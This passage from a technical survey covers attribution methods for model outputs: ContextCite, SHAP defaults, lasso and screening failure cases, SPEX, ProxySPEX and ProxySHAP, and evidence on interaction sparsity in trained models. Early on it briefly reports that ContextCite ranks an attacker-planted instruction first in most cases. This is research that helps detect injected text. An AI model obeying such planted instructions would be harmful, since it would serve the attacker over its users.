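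*ContextCite* compares attribution methods with two tests. One deletes the highest-ranked sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. The other measures how well the summed attributions rank random deletions by their effect. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks, its method needed only 32 evaluations to match or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and single deletions. When an attacker planted an instruction in the text, the method ranked it first more than 95% of the time. A planted instruction is nearly ideal for the lasso because a single feature has a very large effect.

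Later work has kept much of this approach. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same regression to individual tokens, with λ = 0.01, for the same reason, that a language model often relies on a small part of its input. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier outputs to choose each new set instead of drawing all sets at random, which cut evaluations by up to 30% on question-answering benchmarks without lowering attribution quality. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces answers in long contexts, reports that the *ContextCite* regression performs less well there. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still describes the same two tests as the standard measures of quality.

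Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of deleting each token using a number of evaluations that does not grow with the length of the prompt. Their method fades tokens out gradually and expands the output as a Taylor series around the full prompt. Instead of factor sparsity, it assumes that the terms of this series shrink quickly as their order rises, which resembles effect hierarchy. For an error of ε, the method needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

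Sparsity follows from Liaw and colleagues' assumption. The squared sampling errors for all tokens have a bounded sum, so only about 1/ε tokens can have large errors. The algorithm deletes those tokens one at a time and estimates the effects of the rest together. Each evaluation must return derivatives, so the user needs access to the model's internals. The results also have the weaknesses of single deletions. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B.

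### Ten features by default in SHAP

Many users assume factor sparsity without choosing to. According to SHAP's documentation, "num_features(10)" has been the default for feature selection in KernelSHAP since version 0.47.0, so the software keeps ten features and sets all other attributions to zero. Before that, the default used a statistical criterion to select features when the sample covered less than 20% of the possible sets, and otherwise kept them all. The documentation lists no later change to the default, and SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.52.0 to 28 May 2026.

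The attributions must still add up to v(all) − v(none), so the ten remaining features get credit for whatever the others contributed. Suppose a model adds up 20 features, each with a main effect of 1. Each attribution should be 1, but the default setting gives ten features zero and the other ten an average of 2. The default budget of 2p + 2,048 evaluations is 2,088 here, although 21 would be enough to get every attribution exactly right. Setting the number of features to p avoids assuming factor sparsity.

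### Features with no main effect

A feature that acts only through interactions gives main-effect screening nothing to find. Suppose a model computes z₁z₂, and a user screens 11 features with the 12-run Plackett–Burman design:

| Features | Active? | True coefficient | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 | no | 0 | +1/3 |
| 4, 5, 8 | no | 0 | −1/3 |

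The screen discards the only two active features and keeps all nine inert ones. Adding the complement of each run removes the false effects, but all 11 estimates are then zero. Because the output still varies, the user learns that something is missing, but nothing more.

Dropping such a feature can also distort the attributions of others. Take v = z₁ + z₁z₂. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 2. Feature 2 has no main effect and a Shapley value of zero, so it looks safe to drop. But if it is dropped, the second stage holds it at its baseline of −1, so v = z₁ − z₁ = 0 whether feature 1 is on or off. Feature 1 then gets an attribution of zero, although the output rises from 0 to 2 when both features are on.

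Features that are useful only together in a large group have very small but nonzero main effects. If a model outputs 1 only when ten particular sentences are all present, and 0 otherwise, switching on one of them raises the average output over random sets of the other sentences by 1/512, or about 0.002. A screen with a threshold of 0.01 would drop all ten sentences, even though each has a Shapley value of 0.1.

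Effect heredity is the usual reply to this objection. In physical experiments, at least one factor in an interacting pair usually has an active main effect, so screening seldom misses both. It more often finds one factor and misses the other.

A further screen can often find the partner. In the example v = z₁ + z₁z₂, keeping feature 1 on turns the model into 1 + z₂, so feature 2 now has a clear effect. How far this narrows the search depends on the form of heredity. *Ranked Sparsity* (Peterson and Cavanaugh, 2021) gives an example with 30 features, three of which have active main effects. At most three pairs can be active if both features in an interaction must have main effects, compared with up to 84 if one is enough.

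The junta search does not depend on heredity, since it compares outputs for many feature combinations. It would find both features in z₁z₂, but it would need many more evaluations than a main-effect screen.

### Opposite effects in one group

Group screening can also miss large main effects. Suppose a model with eight features computes

v = 3x₁ − 3x₂ + x₅

| Features kept | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
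| none | 0 | – |
| all | 1 | split |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | discard |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | split |
| 5, 6 | 1 | split |
| 7, 8 | 0 | discard |
| 5 | 1 | active |
| 6 | 0 | discard |

The search finds only feature 5, with an attribution of 1. It misses the features with attributions of 3 and −3. Comparing the sum of the attributions it found with v(all) − v(none) doesn't reveal the omission, because both equal 1.

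Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained model, but near cancellation can cause the same error. If the effects were 3 and −2.95, a user who ignores changes below 0.1 would discard the group. Shuffling the features and repeating the search usually exposes the error, since a new random split puts features 1 and 2 in different halves with probability 4/7.

Interactions between groups can also hide features. If the model computes x₁x₅, adding either half of the features alone leaves the output at 0. Keeping all eight gives 1, so the user at least has a warning in this case.

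### Many small effects

The lasso works on individual features, so opposite effects do not cancel as they do within a group. However, it can miss small effects. When the ±1 columns of the design are uncorrelated, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by λ and sets those with magnitude below λ to zero.

Suppose feature 1 has a coefficient of 1 and 100 other features have coefficients of 0.009 each. Each attribution is twice the coefficient. With λ = 0.01, the lasso gives:

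| | True attribution | Lasso attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Each of the other 100 features | 0.018 | 0 |
| Total | 3.8 | 1.98 |

The lasso misses 47% of the total through small effects alone. Its faithfulness is still 0.99 because the 100 small effects account for less than 1% of the variance over random sets. A user who checks only how well the explanation predicts random deletions would not notice the loss.

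Correlated columns cause a further error, since the lasso can give the credit for many small effects to a feature that has none. The six-run supersaturated design for ten features shows this clearly. Suppose the model does not use feature 1, and computes

v = 0.1 × (z₂ + z₅ + z₆ + z₈ + z₉ + z₁₀ − z₃ − z₄ − z₇)

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
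| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 0.3 |
| 2 | − | − | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | −0.3 |
| 3 | − | − | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | −0.3 |
| 4 | + | − | − | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 0.3 |
| 5 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | − | + | − | 0.3 |
| 6 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | − | −0.3 |

The output is 0.3 whenever feature 1 is on and −0.3 whenever it is off. One coefficient of 0.3 fits these runs as well as nine coefficients of size 0.1 and has a smaller penalty, so the lasso selects feature 1 alone. With λ = 0.01, feature 1 gets an attribution of 0.58, while the nine active features, whose true attributions are 0.2 or −0.2, get zero. The true attributions sum to 0.6, so checking the sum would not reveal the error either.

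The signs in this example make the match exact, but random designs have a milder form of the same problem. With 32 random sets, two columns typically have a correlation of about 1/√32, or 0.18. If 96 features have small effects of equal size c, together they typically shift the apparent coefficient of any other feature by √(96/32) × c, or 1.7c. That shift is larger than any one of the effects, so 32 evaluations are too few to show which small effects are real.

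### What a second stage repairs

Peterson and Cavanaugh note that the lasso's penalty biases the coefficients it keeps, though users often accept this in exchange for more stable estimates. Software can remove the shrinkage by refitting the selected features without a penalty, as SHAP's KernelSHAP does. But refitting on the same runs does not remove any false credit. In the six-run example, it would raise feature 1's attribution from 0.58 to 0.6.

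New evaluations remove both the shrinkage and the false credit. In the example with 100 small effects, evaluating the model with and without feature 1 gives its exact attribution of 2. In the six-run example, two evaluations that differ only in feature 1 give the same output, so its attribution is zero.

The second stage cannot restore a feature that the screen dropped, because it never switches that feature on. Comparing the result with v(all) − v(none) shows how much of the total is missing, which is 1.8 with the 100 small effects and 0.6 in the six-run example. The comparison does not show which features account for the missing amount, and it shows no gap when the dropped effects cancel.

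If the missing part consists of many small main effects, the user has to evaluate more sets or stop assuming factor sparsity. For the model with 101 features, 202 evaluations would give every attribution exactly, without screening.

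## Finding a few interactions of any order

Some models, such as the earlier sum of 200 separate products of five features each, satisfy neither factor sparsity nor a low limit on the order of interactions. They may still satisfy effect sparsity, which requires only that a small number s of the Fourier coefficients are large, regardless of their order or the features they involve. These coefficients are hard to find because a thousand features have about 8.3 × 10¹² possible interactions up to order five, too many to list, let alone fit by regression.

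Kang and colleagues' SPEX method searches for interactions without a list of candidates. It chooses feature sets on which the coefficients add up in known groups, then uses the outputs to identify which interaction in each group is large.

### Adding up coefficients in groups

SPEX starts with b switches, each set to +1 or −1. A random binary matrix with b rows and p columns assigns a subset of the switches to each feature, and the feature's code z is the product of its switches' values. The 2^b possible settings therefore produce 2^b feature sets.

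Suppose z₁ = a₁a₂ and z₂ = a₂a₃, where the a's are controls. Then z₁z₂ = a₁a₃, because a₂ multiplied by itself is 1. Every interaction reduces in this way to a product of controls, and only 2^b such products exist. Interactions that reduce to the same product take the same value on every chosen set, so they are completely aliased. A Fourier transform of the 2^b outputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each group of aliased interactions.

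Experimenters usually try to choose a design that keeps important effects separate. SPEX relies on chance and sparsity instead. With 100 features and b = 8, each of the 256 groups typically contains 2⁹² interactions. If only 100 coefficients are large, about 94% of the groups contain at most one of them. When a group contains one large coefficient, the group's sum is close to that coefficient, but it doesn't show which of the 2⁹² interactions is responsible.

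### Identifying the features in an interaction

SPEX identifies an interaction by running the same sets again with a fixed selection of features flipped, so that it replaces those it had kept and keeps those it had replaced. This shift reverses the sign of an interaction's coefficient if it flips an odd number of the interaction's features. Flipping one feature at a time would identify any interaction, because the group's sum would change sign only when the flipped feature is part of the interaction, but this would take p shifts, one per feature.

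Far fewer shifts are enough to find a main effect. The user can number the features in binary and let the jth shift flip every feature with a 1 in the jth digit. The sign changes then give the number of the active feature, so seven shifts cover 100 features. Interactions need more shifts because their sign patterns can match those of other features. For example, the interaction between features 1 and 2 (01 and 10 in binary) changes sign under both of the last two shifts, and so does the main effect of feature 3 (11).

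SPEX therefore takes its shifts from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. The code gives every interaction of up to t features a different pattern of signs, using about t log₂ p shifts.

It also corrects errors, which occur when the smaller coefficients in a group disturb its sum enough to reverse some of the signs. Kang and colleagues prove that the basic decoder still finds the right interaction if the number of wrong signs plus the number of features in the interaction is at most t. With t = 5, it can find a three-feature interaction despite two wrong signs, but a five-feature interaction only if all signs are right. SPEX also has a decoder that can correct more errors by trying reversals of the least certain signs.

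Before accepting an interaction, SPEX checks that it belongs to the group and that its sign pattern correlates strongly with the observed sums. It then subtracts the interaction's estimated contribution and decodes the group again, in case another large term was hidden. SPEX does this with C different matrices. Two interactions that share a group under one matrix usually fall into different groups under another, so a term found under one matrix can be subtracted from its groups under the others.

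### A worked case with four features

Take the value function

v = 4z₁z₂z₃ + z₂ + 2z₄

and a single control a. Features 1, 2 and 3 have the code a, while feature 4 has no control and stays on unless a shift flips it. On these sets z₁z₂z₃ = a³ = a and z₂ = a, so the two terms share a group. The term in z₄ is in the other group, whose product is always 1. Half the sum of the two outputs gives the total for the constant group, and half their difference gives the total for the group of a. For simplicity, the shifts here flip one feature at a time.

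| Feature flipped | Output, a = +1 | Output, a = −1 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | −3 | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 | 3 | −7 | −2 | 5 |

Half the sum changes sign only when feature 4 flips, so that group contains 2z₄. Half the difference changes sign when feature 1, 2 or 3 flips, which identifies z₁z₂z₃. The magnitude of half the difference varies between 3 and 5 because the same group also contains z₂. Averaging the five values with their signs corrected gives 4.2 as a first estimate of the coefficient of z₁z₂z₃.

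Subtracting this estimate leaves 0.8, 1.2, −0.8, 1.2 and 0.8. These values change sign only for feature 2, so the remaining term is z₂, with an estimated coefficient of 0.96. One more round changes the estimate for z₁z₂z₃ to 4.008. Ten of the 16 possible evaluations were enough to find all three terms.

If z₂ also had a coefficient of 4, the half-differences would be 8, 0, −8, 0 and 8. The zeros have no sign, so the user could not tell whether features 1 and 3 are involved. A second matrix that gives the control to feature 1 alone could resolve this. The product z₁z₂z₃ would then be alone in its group, and subtracting that product from the first matrix's group would leave z₂.

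### How many evaluations SPEX needs

SPEX needs about

C × 2^b × t × log₂ p

evaluations. Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, which gives about 25,500 for 100 features. Their actual counts are somewhat higher, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and each matrix also needs its unshifted sets. The last column of the table shows how likely a large coefficient is to have a group to itself under at least one of the three matrices, if 100 large coefficients fall into groups at random.

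| b | Groups per matrix | Evaluations, p = 100 | Evaluations, p = 1,000 | Chance of a group to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,968 | 2,688 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 7,872 | 10,752 | 51% |
| 8 | 256 | 31,488 | 43,008 | 97% |

Increasing the number of features tenfold raises the number of evaluations SPEX needs by only 37%. With 14 features or fewer, however, its default settings require more evaluations than there are feature sets, so the user can evaluate every set instead.

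The number of large coefficients matters much more than the number of features. At b = 4, a hundred large coefficients fall into 16 groups, about six to a group, so hardly any can be decoded unless a few are much larger than the rest. Since the search depends on finding some terms to subtract, it may never get started.

Information theory gives a lower bound on the number of evaluations any such method needs. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats each evaluation as a message carrying at most C_max bits, and shows that finding k active features among d takes more than about (k/C_max) × log₂(d/k) evaluations. Interactions can be counted the same way. 100 features can form 79 million interactions up to order five, and choosing 100 of these requires about 2,100 bits. If each evaluation gave one bit, the minimum would be 2,100 evaluations. SPEX uses 15 times as many, so methods that use fewer evaluations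 may be possible. A real-valued output can carry more than one bit, so the minimum could also be lower than 2,100.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of expansion. A logical AND of ten features has one nonzero dividend, but its Fourier expansion has 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024. SPEX would not find any of them among larger terms. Missing them would barely affect faithfulness, because random sets rarely contain all ten features, but it would remove each feature's Shapley value of 0.1.

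### Predicting the outputs of language models

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews scored by DistilBERT and on 100 questions from each of two reading tests, HotpotQA and DROP, answered by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and its features were sentences. The features for DROP, which requires operations such as counting and sorting, were words. The table gives the average faithfulness at b = 8. LIME is a lasso that gives more weight to sets with few replaced features. The next column is a regression with all main effects and pairs, which was feasible only for shorter inputs.

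| Input | SPEX | LIME | All pairs | Terms found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 150 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – | 100 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 77 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | – | 57 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 79 |
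| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | 73 |

SPEX was more faithful than LIME in every row. Its advantage over a fit with all pairs was small except on the shortest HotpotQA examples, and on inputs of 32 to 63 sentences the fit with all pairs did slightly better. Pairs therefore account for much of what a linear explanation misses on inputs of this length, and the main benefit of SPEX is that it still works when there are too many pairs to fit. Roughly half of the variance on DROP still remained unexplained. In the longest reviews, SPEX found fewer terms than there were words, so most words could not have even a small main effect in the explanation.

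In HotpotQA, human annotators labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than regressions with all interactions up to order three, and it used fewer evaluations. In one example with 128 sentences, its largest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts the gain in faithfulness but considers the comparison with human labels weak evidence that people will understand the explanations. The annotators marked sentences without grouping them, and they were not asked to judge the combinations that SPEX returns.

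A direct intervention is a better test. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a large negative interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This supports the interaction over the Shapley values, though replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether all four words are needed.

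### Interactions built from smaller ones

Tens of thousands of evaluations are too many for a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer because it also assumes that if a high-order interaction is large, some of the interactions among subsets of its inputs are large too. This resembles effect heredity, but it covers interactions of every order and applies to Fourier coefficients.

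They measure it with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest coefficients, the user removes one feature at a time from its set and records the share of the resulting sets that are also among the k largest. The rate is the average of these shares, with the constant term counted as 1. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three score 1. The set {1, 3} scores ½, because {1} is on the list and {3} is not. The rate is

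(1 + 1 + 1 + ½) / 4 = 7/8

The rate was above 80% for every reported k on 20 inputs from two tasks (scoring film reviews with DistilBERT and matching images to captions with CLIP).

A high rate does not by itself prove that the subsets of interactions also have large coefficients, since main effects score 1 whenever the constant term is on the list. A list with the constant, 80 main effects and 19 isolated interactions would reach 81%. A second measure in *ProxySPEX*, the staircase rate, largely rules this out. It is the share of the k largest coefficients whose sets can be built up one feature at a time without leaving the list, and it was close to 100% on both tasks.

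Part of the pattern comes from the choice of expansion. An AND of three features has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset, so its direct subset rate is 1 even though it has only one dividend. So a model could combine features only through ANDs, with no main effects among its dividends, and still look hierarchical by this measure.

The choice of inputs limits the result more seriously. Butler and colleagues obtained the coefficients by running SPEX until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9, so the rate describes value functions that SPEX can already fit well. In the earlier tests at b = 8, average faithfulness was 0.76 for reviews of 256 to 511 words and lower on the longer reading tests. It is unknown whether the interactions that SPEX misses have the same structure. Neither task involved generating text.

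### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX uses decision trees to exploit this structure:

1. Evaluate the model on random feature sets, keeping each feature with probability one half.
2. Train boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, to predict the outputs from the list of kept features.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Fit the kept coefficients to the original outputs again, if cross-validation shows that this helps.

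The third step requires no further evaluations of the model. At a split on feature i, let L be the expansion of the branch where the feature is off and R that of the branch where it is on. The expansion of the whole tree is then

½(L + R) + ½zᵢ(R − L)

Suppose a tree outputs 0 when feature 1 is off. When feature 1 is on, the tree outputs 2 if feature 2 is off and 4 if feature 2 is on. The second branch equals 3 + z₂, so the tree is 1.5 + 1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₁z₂. Applying the rule from the leaves upward gives the exact coefficients of every tree, and adding these across trees gives the ensemble's coefficients.

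Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and the lasso on longer inputs: 20 film reviews and 50 examples each from HotpotQA, DROP and a set of captioned images. Each method used between 2p log₂ p and 8p log₂ p evaluations for p features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso, and the gap widened with more evaluations because the lasso soon stopped improving. On the reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations. Total running time fell by less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because training the trees also takes time.

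About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. Removing the features that ProxySPEX identified as most influential changed the outputs more than removing those the lasso chose.

SPEX itself did no better than the lasso until the budget was large, because of how it groups features. With 100 features, 5,300 evaluations are enough for 16 groups per matrix but not for 64. In choosing features to remove, SPEX outperformed the lasso only on the film reviews. Kang and colleagues had found that SPEX often outperformed linear models even at b = 4, but their tests included much shorter inputs.

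### Training images and attention heads

The same method applies when the features are parts of the training data or of the model. Butler and colleagues treated the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, as features. Each evaluation then involves training a new model on a subset of the images and measuring how confidently it classifies a test image. They used 300,000 models that Andrew Ilyas and co-authors had already trained on random halves of the data. Fifty thousand images form 1.25 billion pairs, so a regression that included every pair was infeasible.

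For 60 test images, ProxySPEX looked for two kinds of interaction between training images. Redundant images, often near-duplicates, have a joint influence smaller than the sum of their separate influences. Complementary images have a larger joint influence than that sum, often because they come from different classes and help to define the boundary between them. The evidence is mostly visual, and the rule for separating the two kinds is imperfect. One group labelled as complementary contained redundant pictures of birds.

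Attention heads are components of a language model that move information between words. Butler and colleagues took 96 heads at a time from three early, three middle or three late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and switched off random selections of them. In each of 5,000 evaluations, they measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They then used the fitted explanations to decide which heads to keep and tested the reduced models on 111 other questions.

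Models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with the lasso or by picking the best of 5,000 random selections. According to *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, pruning sometimes raised accuracy above that of the full model. With 111 questions, each answer is worth 0.9 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance. Heads in the early layers contributed almost independently, but in later layers interactions, mostly between heads of the same layer, accounted for much more of the variance. A linear attribution may therefore be adequate for one part of a model and misleading for another.

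### Correcting the trees

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of its trees, which may differ from those of the model. Keeping only the largest Fourier coefficients adds further error, and refitting them can't restore the ones it dropped. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with ProxySHAP, which calculates Shapley values and their extensions to groups of features directly from the leaves of the trees. This avoids Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as 4^d for a tree of depth d, forcing ProxySPEX to discard most of them. In tests on nine datasets, the direct calculation was usually 2 to more than 10,000 times faster.

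ProxySHAP can also estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the result. This makes the method consistent but introduces sampling noise, which grows quickly with the order of the interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of evaluations is far above p^(k−1), where p is the number of features and k is the highest interaction order. With 100 features and third-order interactions, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 evaluations.

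Across 54 datasets with 12 to 1,776 features, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by a large factor. Many of the tabular models were boosted trees, which favours a tree-based method, but the advantage also held for neural networks. For inputs with more than 1,000 features, the best settings used 2,000 trees of depth three instead of the usual 100 of depth six. A tree of depth three can't represent an interaction among more than three features, so low-order interactions apparently mattered most on these datasets.

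### Interactions that trees miss

ProxySPEX cannot report an interaction that its trees miss. ProxySHAP's correction can recover one in principle, because a missed interaction remains in the trees' errors, but sampling noise may hide it when there are many features and the order is high. Trees miss interactions because they grow greedily, splitting at each step on the feature that most reduces the prediction error. They can still find the interaction in v = z₁ + z₁z₂, because they split on feature 1 first, and feature 2 is then easy to find in the branch where feature 1 is on. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian proved that trees can learn functions of this staircase form, in which each interaction adds one feature to a smaller term.

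For v = z₁z₂, no first split improves the tree's predictions, because the average output is zero whether a given feature is on or off. This is true of features 1 and 2 as well as every inert feature. In a finite sample, the tree will split on whichever feature looks useful by chance. If that is feature 1 or 2, the next split reveals the other, but not if it is an inert feature.

Trees are much less likely to find interactions of higher order. To isolate a product of five features among 100, a tree has to choose four of the five by chance before the last one reduces the error. If all features are equally likely to be chosen, this happens along about one path in 784,000. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do poorly on a synthetic function with ten random interactions of exactly five features and no smaller terms. When the function included all subsets of such interactions, boosted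 trees far outperformed the lasso, random forests and neural networks.

SPEX does not have this difficulty, because its groups and sign patterns do not depend on smaller terms. It suits the model with 200 separate products of five features, where ProxySPEX would fail. OddSHAP also uses boosted trees to choose its interactions, so it has the same weakness as ProxySPEX, but its estimates still approach the exact Shapley values as the number of evaluations grows.

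Other proxies might avoid greedy splitting. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) selects interactions using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. TabPFN captured the interactions well in tests on synthetic functions with a few Fourier terms, including tests with little data and added noise. Each term had at most three features, so the tests did not cover the five-feature products that the trees failed on.

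## Do trained models satisfy the assumptions?

Trained models often satisfy one of the two assumptions, but which one depends on the task. Models that predict from tables mostly need only low-order interactions. Language models that answer questions from documents tend to rely on a few sentences, which can interact at high order. Whether a model satisfies the assumptions also depends on the user's choices, such as the output scale. The same model can have no interactions on one scale and a million on another.

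### Three conditions for few large dividends

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network has relatively few large dividends if it meets three conditions. The value function v is the log-odds of the correct answer, and ū(m) is the average of v(S) − v(none) over all sets S of m features.

1. No interaction involves more than M features, where M is smaller than the total number p.
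2. The average ū(m) never falls as m rises, so the model becomes more confident on average as the user keeps more features.
3. For some constant q > 0 and all m′ ≤ m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^q × ū(m).

Under the third condition, replacing features lowers average confidence only gradually. A sum of main effects with a positive total satisfies this condition with q = 1, because keeping half the features gives, on average, half the rise in confidence.

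The proof turns this limit on averages into a limit on dividends. Let A(k) be the sum of all dividends of order k. A random set of m features contains any given k features with probability C(m, k)/C(p, k), so

ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k)/C(p, k)] × A(k), summed over k from 1 to M

The third condition bounds ū(m) by m^q × ū(1). These averages determine the sums A(k), and Ren and colleagues show that each A(k) is at most of the order of p^(q+δ) × ū(1). The correction δ depends on how far the sums of different orders cancel. Positive and negative dividends within order k may also cancel. If a share η of their total size remains after this cancellation, at most |A(k)|/(τ|η|) of them can have size τ or more. The proof does not use the network's architecture.

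To check the conditions, Ren and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading test, and used ten words from each as features. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so they could calculate every dividend and measure sparsity without imposing it. They counted a dividend as large if it exceeded 5% of the largest.

| Language model | Sentences that meet condition 2 | Large dividends per sentence | Upper bound from the theorem |
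|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

The exponent q was between about 0.9 and 1.5, close to the value for a sum of main effects. High-order dividends were usually near zero. Sentences that violated the second condition had more large dividends, 43 to 80 on average, but far fewer than 1,024. Networks for images, tables and three-dimensional shapes showed the same pattern.

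These results support effect sparsity, but only for ten features. Ten features have 55 main effects and pairwise interactions, so 30 to 50 large dividends would also fit a model in which most words interact with most others. The test can't show whether the number of large dividends stays near 50 with 100 features or grows with the number of possible interactions.

### How fine-tuning changes the interactions

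Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report more recent measurements in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*. They applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families. The training tasks covered emotion labels, legal questions and general instructions. They used a small selection of words from each prompt as features, and report that fewer than ten pieces of text are often enough to explain a prediction.

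Zhang and colleagues plotted the interactions for 20 inputs in each of four combinations of model and dataset. A few interactions were large and most were close to zero, but part of this sparsity comes from the method. It gives every set of features both an AND term and an OR term, about twice as many terms as there are outputs, so many combinations of terms fit the outputs equally well. It then chooses the combination with the smallest total size, and may also adjust each output by up to 1% of the difference between v(all) and v(none). The plots therefore show that a sparse description exists, a weaker result than showing that the ordinary dividends are sparse. Zhang and colleagues also restate the theorem's three conditions but do not test them.

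The changes during training are more informative because the same method produced every measurement. Within roughly the first 1,000 steps, fine-tuning removed many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects almost cancelled. The remaining interactions were mostly low-order, and usually more than half of them, weighted by strength, also appeared in a second language model. With further training, new high-order interactions appeared as the gap between training and test loss widened. A design that assumes low-order interactions may therefore suit a model less well once it overfits.

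### Mean dimension

The mean dimension of a function is the average order of its terms, weighted by their variance:

ν = Σ |u| σ²(u) / σ², summed over all non-empty sets u

The mean dimension is 1 for a sum of main effects and p for a single interaction among all p features. Hoyt and Owen (2020) measured it in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixels. For the ten scores that the network converts into probabilities, the mean dimension was between 1.35 and 2.0.

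A low mean dimension limits how much variance high-order interactions can account for. Every term has an order of at least 1, so terms of order k or more account for at most (ν − 1)/(k − 1) of the variance. With ν = 2, interactions among 100 or more pixels account for at most about 1%. But interactions among three or more pixels could account for up to half, so a low mean dimension does not justify ignoring interactions beyond pairs. It also does not support factor sparsity, because a sum over all 784 pixels has a mean dimension of 1.

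*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn and Feinauer, 2022) extended the measurement to three common families of image networks: LeNet, ResNet and DenseNet. The strength of interactions differed between architectures and changed during training, so the figures for one digit classifier may not hold for other image models.

### What transformers learn easily

Theory gives some reason to expect low orders in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies transformers that read strings of n bits and output +1 or −1. The average sensitivity of such a function is the number of bits that change the output when flipped individually, averaged over all strings. It equals Σ |u| σ²(u), the numerator of the mean dimension.

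| Function of n bits | Average sensitivity | Active features | Highest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of five chosen bits | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Majority | grows like √n, about 8 for n = 101 | n | n if n is odd |
| Parity of all bits | n | n | n |

Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input, as it does when computing parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), tiny random changes to its parameters will noticeably change its outputs on long inputs. The parameter settings that compute such functions are isolated, so training is unlikely to find them. Hahn and Rofin use this result to explain earlier experiments, including one from 2023 in which Abbe and co-authors found that transformers tend to generalize towards functions of low degree, which contain only low-order interactions.

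The theorem is less restrictive than a limit on interaction order would be. The parity of five bits has a sensitivity of 5 however long the input is, and experiments that Hahn and Rofin cite found that transformers learn such functions well. The theory therefore makes interactions among most of the features unlikely but allows high-order interactions among a few features, which is the case factor sparsity describes. The restriction also disappears when the transformer can write down intermediate steps, as current reasoning models do before they answer.

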